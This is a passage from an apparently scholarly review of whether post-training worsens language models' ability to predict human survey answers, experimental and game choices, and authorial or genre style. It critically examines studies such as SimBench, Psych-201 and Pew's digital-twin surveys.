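Hedging by the base models doesn't explain why post-trained models got worse. The post-trained models' answers were further from people's answers when people disagreed more, even after Hu and colleagues accounted for differences between models and datasets. A model that gives a 95/5 split whenever it can identify the majority would show the same pattern.

Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the causes with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of post-training into a part that passes through the entropy of the model's answers and a part that doesn't. Post-training lowered normalised entropy by 0.11, and each unit of entropy corresponded to 15.60 points of score, so the loss through this route was about 1.74 points. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute mainly to better understanding of the instructions, so the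 net gain was 4.72 points.

The analysis is presented as causal, but it can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of changing how answers were obtained. Every base model gave token probabilities and every post-trained model stated percentages, so the 6.46 points include any effect of that difference. The 15.60 points per unit of entropy may also partly reflect the reward for hedging. The analysis makes it plausible that two opposing effects exist, but their sizes are uncertain.

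Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on records of psychological experiments rather than trained to be an assistant. It scored 8.54, between the base model's 1.21 and the assistant's 16.56. Like the base model, it did better when people disagreed more. So fine-tuning can improve the score without producing the assistant's pattern.

### Groups within a population

Predicting how a specific group would answer is closer to what a predictor should be able to do than matching a whole country's answers. Hu and colleagues compared five leading models' scores on the same questions with and without a group in the prompt. All five scored lower with a group, by between 1.27 and 4.61 points. By type of group, the drop was largest when the prompt described how religious people were, at 9.91 points, compared with 4.97 for political affiliation or ideology, 1.50 for age and 1.24 for gender.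 The drops would probably be smaller on randomly selected questions, since these were ones on which groups differ most.

A lower score doesn't show what went wrong, because a model would lose points either for repeating the national figures regardless of the group or for caricaturing the group.

Suh and colleagues devised a better test, which compares a model's answers for one group with the real answers of other groups. Among people, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. If a model uses the description of the group, its answers for college graduates should be closer to those of people with some college education than to those of people who never finished high school. The Llama 2 7B base model's answers varied with the prompt, but they didn't follow this pattern. The model is old and small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a base model is conditionable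 on every description a researcher might give it.

Its overall match was poor too. On OpinionQA, a uniform guess has an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178 from people's answers, and two random samples of the same people differ by 0.031. The table gives the distances for four base models when they answered from only a description of the group, and after Suh and colleagues fine-tuned them on survey data.

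| Base model | Prompt only | After fine-tuning on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Suh and colleagues trained their models on SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 questions from other waves of the American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups. The loss was the KL divergence from each group's real distribution of answers to the model's, so the models learned the percentage for each answer and not just the most common one. A model trained only on the most common answer did much worse.

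The improvement also carried over to questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and to groups that were not in the training data. After training, Llama 2 7B showed the pattern by education that it had lacked before, although its training data covered only two of the six education levels. Much of the information was probably already in the base model, and the prompt had failed to bring it out, because a few thousand questions could hardly have taught the model the views of groups missing from its training data.

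Suh and colleagues also tested one post-trained model, Llama 2 7B Chat. With a prompt alone, it matched people's answers less well than the base model did, because it often put most of its probability on a single option letter such as "A". Fine-tuning on surveys spread its answers out again. But on the General Social Survey the fine-tuned chat model remained significantly worse than the fine-tuned base model, so in this pair the same survey training didn't fully reverse the effect of post-training. Suh and colleagues chose base models for their main experiments partly because of this result and partly because earlier work had found the same.

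### Answer order and wording

A model's preference for the letter "A" is unrelated to opinions, but it makes the result depend on the order of the options. Suppose people split 70/30 and a model always gives 90 percent to the first option. The model's distance from people is 0.20 if the popular answer comes first and 0.60 if it comes second. Averaging the model's answers over both orders gives 50/50, a uniform guess. A single order can therefore make a model with no information seem either fairly good or terrible. If a test doesn't vary the order, a change in letter preference after post-training may also look like a change in opinion.

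Wording causes a similar problem. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, cites earlier findings that models react to changes in wording that don't affect people, and lack human habits such as agreeing with whatever statement the questionnaire contains. A good predictor should be sensitive to the same changes in wording as people are, and a close match on one wording doesn't establish this.

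A close match on single questions also doesn't establish that the simulated people are consistent. Suppose half the population supports each of two laws, and the same people support both. A model that answers each question at random, half the time in favour, will match both results exactly. Yet a quarter of its respondents will support only the first law and another quarter only the second, when no real person holds either combination. The total variation distance is zero on each question and 0.5 on the pair. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) cites recent evidence that a model can do well on separate questions but reproduce the correlations between them poorly. This is a serious gap for conditioning, because a person's earlier answers don't change the later ones as they should.

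### Prediction or recall

Survey results are public, so they may be in a model's training data. Hu and colleagues think this is unlikely to have affected SimBench much. Most of their sources store the data in files for statistical software, which are of little use as training text, and a model trained on thousands of individual answers would still have to add them up for each group. They also point out that the best models scored only about 60 on OpinionQA, where memorisation would be easiest.

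These arguments are stronger for small groups than for whole populations. Polling organisations publish the national percentages in ordinary articles, and a model that had memorised only some of them could easily score 60. SimBench scores also correlated closely (0.94) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, across eight models. Recall of facts about public opinion could explain this correlation, but it could equally be explained by a broad knowledge of society that helps a model predict opinions it has never seen.

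Unpublished data gives a cleaner test because models can't have memorized the results. *Beyond Averages* (2026) used one such dataset, from a 2010 experiment in which Koreans bought instant noodles under 12 different promotions. The models reproduced fairly well how preferences changed from one promotion to another, but not the spread of people's answers, especially the few large purchases. As in SimBench, asking for explicit reasoning made the match worse, this time across several model families and sizes.

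Simple methods can also predict answers without understanding the topic. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with others that have a similar meaning, so these methods fill in missing answers from the similarity of the sentences alone. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with two such methods. The language models generally did better, but on the survey that was hardest for every method, the simple methods did as well when 20 percent of the answers were known. A study that gives a model some of a person's answers should therefore include such a baseline before crediting the model with knowledge of people.

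### Surveys from 2026

The newest large test, Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), used questions about current events. Researchers repeated three waves of the American Trends Panel from January to April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. They built a "digital twin" for each person, a prompt with that person's characteristics, and had each twin answer separately. The three waves had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 twins (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026).

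Over nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from people's by an average of 12 percentage points. The errors were larger within each party, at 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, including people who lean towards each party. On nearly half the questions, there was at least one option that no twin chose. On abortion, for example, the twins came close to the share of Americans who want it legal in all or most cases (62 percent, against 60). But no twin answered that it should be illegal in all cases, which is the view of 11 percent of Americans.

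Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives more examples of near-unanimity. Of the twins, 98 percent answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 percent of Americans. The twins were also too accurate on a factual question, with 98 percent correctly naming a First Amendment right, compared with 52 percent of people.

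Some of this uniformity could come from the study's design rather than the model's predictions. Pew Research Center found that 95 percent of the Republican twins had a favourable view of Israel, while the real figure was 58 percent. If the model had estimated a 58 percent chance for every Republican and each twin had given its likeliest answer, all of them would have been favourable. This example is too simple, because the twins' prompts contained much more than party, but the same mechanism would exaggerate any majority. SimBench avoids it by asking for percentages, so the twins' errors don't directly contradict the better SimBench results.

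Trump's approval rating offers a rare chance to separate recall from prediction. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that it fell from 37 percent in January to 34 percent in April, while the twins gave 46 percent both times. The real figure had last been that high in February 2025, at 47 percent, so the model may have reproduced an old poll. But recall alone can't explain the result among Republicans. 88 percent of the Republican twins approved, compared with 84 percent of real Republicans in February 2025 and 69 percent in April 2026. The twins were close on Democrats, whose views had barely changed. The model seems to have exaggerated party loyalty as well as missed the decline.

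Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, reached a different result. Their system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, and larger models did not help. Verasight, which published the work, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. Still, if recall accounted for much of the system's success, one would expect it to do well on commonly polled questions and badly on the rest, as it did.

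Pew's researchers also gave some of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's twins were more extreme than real Americans, while Claude Opus 4.6's were more moderate. Both models are post-trained, so post-training doesn't push every model's answers in the same direction. People outside the two companies don't have the base models, so they can't tell which errors post-training introduced.

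## The case for predicting people's choices in experiments and games

Surveys show how a group's answers are divided, but a simulated patient or student has to respond as one person would, and what a person does next depends on what has already happened to them. For example, someone who has just lost money on a gamble may turn down the next one. Some researchers therefore test whether a model can predict a person's next choice from that person's history. Experiments in psychology and economics suit this test because they record what each participant saw and did, in order. Many also study situations in which people make predictable mistakes, so a model that always predicts that people will answer correctly will do badly.

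### Scoring a choice

Binz and colleagues write out each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, the stimuli and every response, and put markers around the responses. The model reads the transcript, and only the tokens between the markers count towards its score. If y₁, …, yₖ are the tokens of one response, the loss on that response is

−Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | all the text before yᵢ)

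and the model's score is the average over all responses. This is the loss on human text again, but only for the words that record a decision. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the same score for tests of how people understand computer code, and counts each gap in a fill-in-the-gaps task as a separate response.

In one experiment that Binz and colleagues include, people see compound words and press E if the word exists in English or R if it doesn't. One participant pressed R for "seaplane", which does exist, and E for "bloodshed". A model that assigns the correct key a probability of 95 percent each time has an average loss of 1.52 on these two responses. A model that assigns it 70 percent has an average loss of 0.78, because it gave the participant's mistake a higher probability.

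Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use a different score. They stop the text just before a decision, take the model's probabilities for the permitted choices and rescale them to add up to one. If a model gives "accept" 45 percent, "reject" 15 percent and everything else 40 percent, its rescaled prediction is a 75 percent chance of acceptance. This doesn't penalise a model for being unsure of the format, but the result means little if the permitted choices had hardly any probability before rescaling.

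### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues' dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Researchers responded to a public call with data on gambles, moral dilemmas, memory, economic games and tasks in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants from each contributed dataset, up to 100, as a test set. They compared base and post-trained versions of three model families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3.

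The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. The average gap was 0.11 for instruct models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to process images.

The reasoning models' decline, a d of 0.14, is below even the 0.2 that the usual rule of thumb calls a small effect. If the losses were normally distributed, a random response from a reasoning model's results would have a higher loss than a random one from the base model's only 54 percent of the time. But d divides the difference in average loss by the spread of the losses, which is wide partly because some human choices are much easier to predict than others. If that spread is 1 in natural logarithms, a d of 0.14 means that the base model typically gives a person's choice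 about 1.15 times the probability that a reasoning model gives it. That hardly matters for one choice, but over 100 choices it makes the whole record about 1.2 million times as probable under the base model. For comparison, Centaur, the model fine-tuned on experimental records, improved by 0.28 on tasks outside its training data, twice the reasoning models' decline.

The gap for Qwen's instruct models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Newer assistants may still predict people as well as older ones did, since they start from better base models. The trend comes from a single model family, so it may reflect one developer's choices.

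Post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. To explain the result for reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models absorb people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. For psycholinguistics, their explanation is that base models are above all models of human language.

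### More than overconfidence

Binz and colleagues found that, in experiments with a fixed list of options, the post-trained models were also less accurate than the base models at predicting participants' choices. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because it would raise a model's loss without changing which option it ranked as most likely. Post-training therefore changed some of those rankings, though the result doesn't show how much of the higher loss comes from overconfidence.

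Prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. The main results use plain transcripts for all models, because chat templates raised the post-trained models' losses when predicting people, especially for Qwen3. However, the reasoning models couldn't reason before each choice, because the method scores the transcript as it stands.

### Descriptions of the participant

Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by describing the person it should imitate. Psych-201 includes personal details for many participants, so Binz and colleagues could test whether such descriptions help predict individuals' behavior. They placed a short interview before the transcript, covering the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available.

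The descriptions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from −0.02 for the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B to 0.02 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. It stayed small even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

This looks like a failure of conditioning, but a perfect predictor might not have gained much either. Write C for the next choice, H for the session so far and D for the description. The most that a description can lower a perfect predictor's average loss is the conditional mutual information

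I(C; D | H) = H(C | H) − H(C | H, D)

where H(· | ·) on the right is the uncertainty that remains about the choice. If 50 earlier choices already show that a participant is cautious, their age may add little. A better test would measure the benefit on the first few choices, when the model has little else to go on, and compare it with the benefit to a statistical model fitted to the same people. Without such a comparison, the result shows that descriptions are of little practical use alongside a long record, but not that the models ignore them.

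Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, show that personal information can help a model that has learned to use it. They gave models part of a person's record, such as answers about family and work, and asked them to predict answers that had been withheld, such as whether cheating on taxes is ever justified. Across 29 areas of behaviour, leading general-purpose models averaged 0.393 to 0.418 in accuracy, while a model that Ye and colleagues had trained on human data reached 0.504. They attribute the gap to ordinary post-training, which they say rewards answers that raters find helpful or socially desirable and does nothing to preserve differences between individuals. Their comparison can't confirm this, because their model had trained on most of the 29 areas and the general-purpose models' accuracy before post-training is unknown.

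### What the history contributes

A long record also allows a model to predict well for the wrong reason. In the keyboard experiment, a model could notice that someone usually presses R and predict R again without considering the word. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) makes this worry precise by dividing the prompt into four parts:

P(Cₜ₊₁ | I, S₁:ₜ₊₁, F₁:ₜ, C₁:ₜ)

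Here, I stands for the instructions, S for the stimuli up to and including the current one, F for the feedback after each past choice, and C for the participant's choices. The strongest version of the worry is that the past choices alone carry all the available information about the next one. A researcher can test this by removing the instructions, masking the content of the stimuli and feedback, or leaving only the choices, and measuring how much worse the predictions get.

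Base models are practised at continuing whatever pattern a text contains, so part of their advantage on Psych-201 could come from following the patterns in a transcript more closely rather than from knowing more about people. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) makes such copying harder by giving a model a person's record in one task and asking it to predict their choices in a different one. Knowing that the person tends to press R is useless in the new task, but knowing that they tend to take risks may still help. Giving base and post-trained models this test would show which of them had learned something about the person.

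### Games over several rounds

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models could predict 10,050 decisions by people playing against an opponent. Their 120 pairs of base and post-trained models came from 23 families. There were four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and the participant accepts or rejects each offer.
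- In negotiation, the players exchange prices for an item, and the participant can also leave to trade with someone else for no gain.
- In persuasion, a seller recommends a product in each of 20 rounds, and the participant decides whether to buy it. The seller profits from every sale, whatever the quality.
- In the repeated matrix games, each player picks one of two actions in each of ten rounds, and the payoffs depend on both choices. One of these was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

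For each pair and game, Shapira and colleagues correlated each model's predictions with people's decisions and counted the model with the higher correlation as the winner. The base model won 213 of 235 comparisons. They also tested single decisions without any history, using matrix games that people play only once and choices between two lotteries. The table lists wins for base models first and post-trained models second.

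| Setting | All rounds | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 : 4 | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 : 1 | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 : 4 | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 : 13 | – | – |
| One-shot matrix games | – | 14 : 57 | – |
| Lotteries | – | 28 : 62 | – |

In the main comparison, base models received plain text and post-trained models received their chat template, and the base models won by 9.7 to 1. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and to 5.3 to 1 when both received the template. The difference in prompts therefore probably explains part of the margin, but not why the base models won.

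Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference in most cases. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation across ten versions, including ones that called the participant selfish, emotional or fair-minded. Base models may predict choices better, but a poor prompt can more easily make their predictions unusable. This happened with four other versions, most of which lacked a half-finished line of structured text for the model to complete with a decision. Without that line, the base models gave the permitted choices less than 10 percent of their probability.

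### What the win counts conceal

Correlation measures whether a model's predictions rise and fall with people's choices, not whether the predicted probabilities are right. Suppose people accept 70 percent of good offers and 30 percent of bad ones, and both kinds are equally common. A model that predicts these percentages has a correlation of 0.4 with the individual decisions, and so does a model that predicts 99 percent for good offers and 97 percent for bad ones. Correlations of about 0.4, which many of the base models reached in bargaining, can therefore come from an excellent predictor or a badly calibrated one.

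One advantage of this measure is that overconfidence can weaken a positive correlation but can't make it negative, because it doesn't change the order of the predictions. In bargaining, Mistral Small's correlation fell from 0.32 before post-training to −0.31 after it. The post-trained model gave higher chances of acceptance to the offers that people tended to refuse. This agrees with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training changes more than confidence.

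A count of wins also doesn't measure how large each win was. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median difference in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only 0.11 in the repeated matrix games, even though base models won those by 81 to 13.

The size of the base models' lead depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair from a game if either model gave the permitted choices less than 80 percent of its probability on average, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. These filters removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons. Without them, base models still won 380 to 100, but the ratio fell from 9.7 to 1 to 3.8 to 1. In persuasion games, the correlation filter removed 13 of the post-trained models' 17 wins and only 3 of the base models' 35.

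The significance tests wrongly treat the comparisons as independent. All the models predicted the same decisions, about two-fifths of the comparisons involved Qwen models, and some pairs shared a post-trained model. The reported probability of a chance result, below 1 in 10⁴⁰, is therefore far too small. Base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which is more convincing evidence than the significance tests.

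Participants always played against an AI. They knew this was possible in the matrix games, but in the other three they saw only a name such as "Alice". The results therefore describe how people respond to offers and arguments that language models wrote, and people may bluff and retaliate differently against each other. Using AI opponents seems unlikely to favour the base models, though, because the opponents' messages should be more familiar to post-trained models.

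### Do post-trained models predict what people endorse?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a "normative bias". Raters reward responses that are cooperative, fair and appropriate, so the model learns to predict what people approve of instead of what they do. Over several rounds, people bluff, take revenge and build reputations, and the post-trained model fails to predict this. People have less opportunity to do these things in a single decision, so they stay closer to the norm and the post-trained model does better.

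They propose a mechanism based on the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. If π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this objective is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

If the base model assigns a probability of 60 percent to refusal, and the reward for acceptance is higher by 2β, the trained model will assign a probability of 83 percent to acceptance. But a bonus of the same size for every acceptance would leave the offers in the same order of predicted acceptance, so it couldn't produce the negative correlations. The bonus would have to be largest for the offers that people refuse. The account also assumes that training on a model's own replies changes its predictions about people.

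*should we train llms to be human*, a forum response to Binz and colleagues, asks whether a model that no longer behaves like a person must also be worse at modelling people in the third person. Shapira and colleagues have relevant evidence, because in one of their prompts they told the models to predict what a participant had decided. Base models beat post-trained models by 105 to 3 with that prompt. However, Shapira and colleagues read the predictions from token probabilities, and the larger post-trained models in SimBench did well when they stated percentages.

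The reversal on single decisions counts against the simplest alternative, that post-training just makes models worse at everything. It gives less support to a normative bias, because "normative" can mean either what game theory prescribes or what people approve of. Shapira and colleagues show that post-trained models' predictions for one-shot games are closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters would be unlikely to call cooperative. If post-training favoured approved behaviour, it should have hurt predictions there, but post-trained models won those games by 57 to 14.

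The one-shot results are also inconsistent. The paper's list of individual results gives correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model in these games, so no pair should have passed the 0.3 filter, yet the paper counts 71 valid pairs. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the lotteries and the first rounds are better evidence of a reversal, though among the first rounds only the bargaining result is clearly beyond chance.

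Another explanation is that post-trained models are better at understanding a task from instructions, while base models are better at learning from the record of past rounds. This would produce the same reversal, because the first round has no record. It also fits the lottery results better. The Gemma 7B base model had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's lottery choices, compared with 0.61 after post-training, so it may not have understood the question. Qwen's base models evidently did understand it. Among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model had the higher correlation in 12, the post-trained model had it in two, and the other two were tied. If post-training helped because people's lottery choices follow a norm, it should have helped Qwen too.

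The same explanation could reconcile the two studies. Binz and colleagues found that post-training hurt predictions in every type of experiment, including risky choices similar to the lotteries Shapira and colleagues used. Their transcripts contained each participant's earlier choices, while Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery alone and compared the prediction with the share of people who chose each option. The studies also used different scores, so their results aren't directly comparable. They aren't entirely independent either, because Psych-201 includes the data that Shapira and colleagues used for both kinds of matrix game.

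Learning from the record would have to involve more than copying a person's last choice. In bargaining, acceptance ends the game, so anyone still playing has refused every offer so far. Copying would therefore predict a refusal every time and miss the offer the person finally accepts. One could show both models a few other people's choices before a one-shot game or lottery to distinguish between the two explanations. If base models then caught up, they had lacked information about the task, whereas if they stayed behind, that would support the idea of a normative bias.

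### Predicting people and acting like them

The earlier *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) judged post-training more favourably, crediting RLHF with an important part in bringing models closer to human behaviour. But it used the models as participants in psychological experiments, which tests how a model acts rather than how well it predicts people's choices. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that always played the equilibrium strategy would be a poor guide to human players, who often depart from it.

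A model that predicts people's choices well may still not act like a person, because when it acts it has to continue from its own choices. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested models on a task in which they first gather evidence and then judge which cue is most probable. People gathered evidence almost optimally and lost accuracy mainly in the final judgement. Models that reasoned at length lost accuracy mainly in gathering evidence. Centaur was trained on human choices but performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models.

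## The case for testing the response to author, date, genre and examples

Loss on human text, survey answers and recorded choices all test a model in whatever context the data supply. A model can do well on these tests by predicting well on average, yet its output may still change too little, or in the wrong direction, when the context changes. Some researchers therefore test the change directly. If a prompt names a different author, date or genre, or contains examples from a different source, the model's output should change as real writing or answers would.

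### Scoring a passage under two labels

The plainest test takes a passage that somebody really wrote and computes its log-probability twice, once with its true label in the prompt and once with a wrong one. Write x for the passage, c for the true label and c′ for the wrong one. The gap is

Δ(x) = log q(x | c) − log q(x | c′)

A model whose predictions don't depend on the label has a gap of zero. The table uses invented figures to show how the results might look for 200 tokens of a newspaper column.

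| Label in the prompt | Base: true | Base: wrong | Base: gap | Post-trained: true | Post-trained: wrong | Post-trained: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | −560 | −572 | 12 | −640 | −643 | 3 |
| Date | −563 | −569 | 6 | −642 | −642 | 0 |
| Genre | −565 | −595 | 30 | −645 | −670 | 25 |

An ordinary loss test would show only that the loss rose from about 2.8 to 3.2 per token. The gaps show that this imaginary post-trained model still responds to genre, has lost most of its response to the author and doesn't respond to the date. A gap of 12 means that the passage is about 160,000 times as probable under the right name as under the wrong one, while a gap of 3 means that it is only about 20 times as probable. Anything that makes the passage equally hard to predict under both labels cancels out of the gap. The gap for a whole passage also doesn't depend on how a model divides text into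 tokens, so it can be compared across model families.

A larger gap isn't always better. In the knife example, a model that reproduces the true frequencies (a product description in 90 percent of reviews and 10 percent of horror stories) has an average gap of 1.76 on real reviews and a loss of 0.325 under the true label. A model that exaggerates the frequencies to 99 and 1 percent has a larger average gap, 3.68, but also a higher loss, 0.470. An overconfident post-trained model could therefore seem more responsive than its base model.

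One remedy is to fit the temperature on other text first. In this example, a temperature of 2.1 would turn 99/1 back into 90/10. Another is to use the gap, Δ, to infer the label. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the model's implied probability for the true one is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). A researcher can then check whether labels given a probability of 80%, for example, are correct about 80% of the time.

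A famous name might raise the probability of any passage, whoever wrote it. Researchers can remove this effect by testing passages from both writers under both names and adding the two gaps between the right and wrong name, because the effect widens one gap as much as it narrows the other. The passages should cover the same subjects, or the model may match a football column to a football writer by topic alone. They should also be absent from the training data, which is hard to arrange when testing dates because most digitized old text may already be in it.

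The label should help most in the opening sentences, because after a few hundred words the model can infer much of the same information from the passage itself.

No published study seems to have run this test on both a base model and its post-trained version. The available evidence is less direct, and much of it is about what models write rather than the probabilities they assign to human text.

### Authors

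Literary theorists distinguish the real author of a text from the implied author, the person readers infer from the writing. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) tested whether post-trained models could still take on many implied authors. The prompts asked for different kinds of stories, for different audiences, by people of varying education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. Three OpenAI models each wrote one story for each of 1,458 prompts. The oldest model had undergone only instruction tuning, text-davinci-003 had also undergone RLHF, and gpt-3.5-turbo had received further training for conversation.

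Hamilton then used software to group stories with similar vocabulary. Most of the older models' stories did not fit into any coherent group. The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo formed many groups, because the model kept reusing the same plot elements and the character names Amara, Rachel and Mary, whatever author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to vary its implied author.

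The study is now mainly of historical interest. It had no base model for comparison, and no stories by real people from these groups to show how much an author's background should change a story. Repeated names are a sign of low variety, but a model could write very varied stories that are just as unaffected by the requested author.

More recent studies have models imitate real writers. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gives a model samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then has it write its own version of that text. Because the summary fixes the content, the remaining differences from the original should mostly be stylistic.

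In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six post-trained models on 100 Amazon reviewers with especially consistent styles. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a review of a different kind of product in the same style. To compare styles, Gupta and Ishihara used a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts by the same author close together. On average, two real reviews by one person were 0.197 apart and two by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was within 0.265 of the person's own reviews.

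Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 percent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. With a simple prompt, 743 sentences in its reviews exactly matched sentences in the samples, whereas two sets of reviews by the same people had only 58 exact matches between them. A prompt that strongly warned against copying only reduced the count to 690.

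The other five models' reviews were, on average, further from the target's style than another person's reviews would be. The models could still have used the samples, because a model could follow every difference between reviewers while always adding habits of its own that place all its reviews far from every human's. Gupta and Ishihara found that most models' reviews formed clusters away from the human ones. A test of change would measure whether the review a model writes for one person is closer to that person's style than the review it writes for someone else.

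The prompting method may also matter a great deal. Gupta and Ishihara deliberately kept to simple methods that an ordinary fraudster might use. They cite earlier work in which more elaborate attacks with open models fooled author-verification systems in up to 78 percent of attempts.

None of these experiments shows what post-training changed, because none compared a model with its own base version, and no published study of author imitation seems to have done so. Base models may not be especially good at imitating authors either. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) describes earlier research on news text from base models, which found that human writers differed more from each other than from any of the models, each of which wrote rather like an average journalist.

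### Genres

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares base and post-trained models across six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. The researchers took thousands of English texts and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They had each model continue the first chunk in the same style, then compared the continuation with the author's second chunk, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to study how genres differ.

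The Llama 3 base models used these features at rates close to people's. Their instruct versions and GPT-4o wrote in a denser style with more nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "smiling at the crowd, she sat down", 5.3 times as often as people did, and the word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its continuations. The base models had different faults. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one continuation repeated it 308 times.

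The larger models mostly had the same habits as the smaller ones. The base models' style was closer to human writing than the post-trained models' style was, but still recognisable. Reinhart and colleagues could distinguish the base models' texts from human ones about 75 percent of the time with a simple statistical classifier, well below the figure for the post-trained models. A more flexible classifier, which could take account of combinations of features, was typically right 93 to 98 percent of the time.

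Averages over a whole collection are weak evidence about conditioning, though. Suppose people use a feature 10 times per thousand words in fiction and 30 times in academic prose, and the collection has equal amounts of both. A model that uses it 20 times in each genre matches the human average while ignoring genre. Another model that uses it 20 times in fiction and 40 times in academic prose is 50 percent too high on average, but it responds correctly to the change of genre. The overused words are better evidence. Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of them would be unremarkable in fiction but look out of place in news articles or academic papers, where post-trained models also use them.

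Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, come closer to a proper genre test because they also plot individual texts by genre. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts in British English and Czech, and compared each continuation with the rest of the original. They combined the separate features into broader dimensions, six for English and eight for Czech. One English dimension runs from narrative to non-narrative writing, and another from involved writing, such as conversation, to informational writing. A model's score on dimension d is

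b_d = mean(human continuation − model continuation) / SE(second human part − first human part)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts, which allows for changes in people's own style as a text goes on. The overall score is the length of the vector, √(Σ b_d²), and a lower score means a closer match.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored best in English. On average, its texts shifted from the human ones about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. The older base model davinci-002 also did very well, especially on a dimension where almost every post-trained model was too explicit about what it was referring to. Its texts shifted by similar amounts in every genre, with no noticeable outliers. The instruct version of Llama 3.1 405B failed completely on some texts, which got nearly identical scores whatever the style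 of the original.

Two versions of GPT-3.5, one for continuing text and one for chat, show the clearest difference between genres. They wrote news and academic texts in similar styles, but their humour, mystery, romance and general fiction differed considerably. An average over all genres would have understated the change in fiction. Both versions had undergone RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training as a whole.

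Prompts may explain part of the base models' advantage. The base models continued the text without being told to, but Milička and colleagues had to instruct the post-trained models to continue in the same style and write at least five thousand words. Without an instruction to continue, the post-trained models tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it. When this short prompt was replaced with ChatGPT's long standard instructions plus a request to continue, GPT-3.5's style moved closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own earlier style. A researcher who used only one prompt could easily mistake such an effect for a change in what the model can do. Temperature had no systematic effect.

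The base models' advantage has limits, because a base model can't reproduce a genre in a language it hasn't learned well enough to write. Neither version of Llama produced usable Czech, and neither did davinci-002. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, almost as bad as the worst scores in English. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the Czech score adds up two more dimensions and a standard error shrinks as a collection grows.

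### Dates

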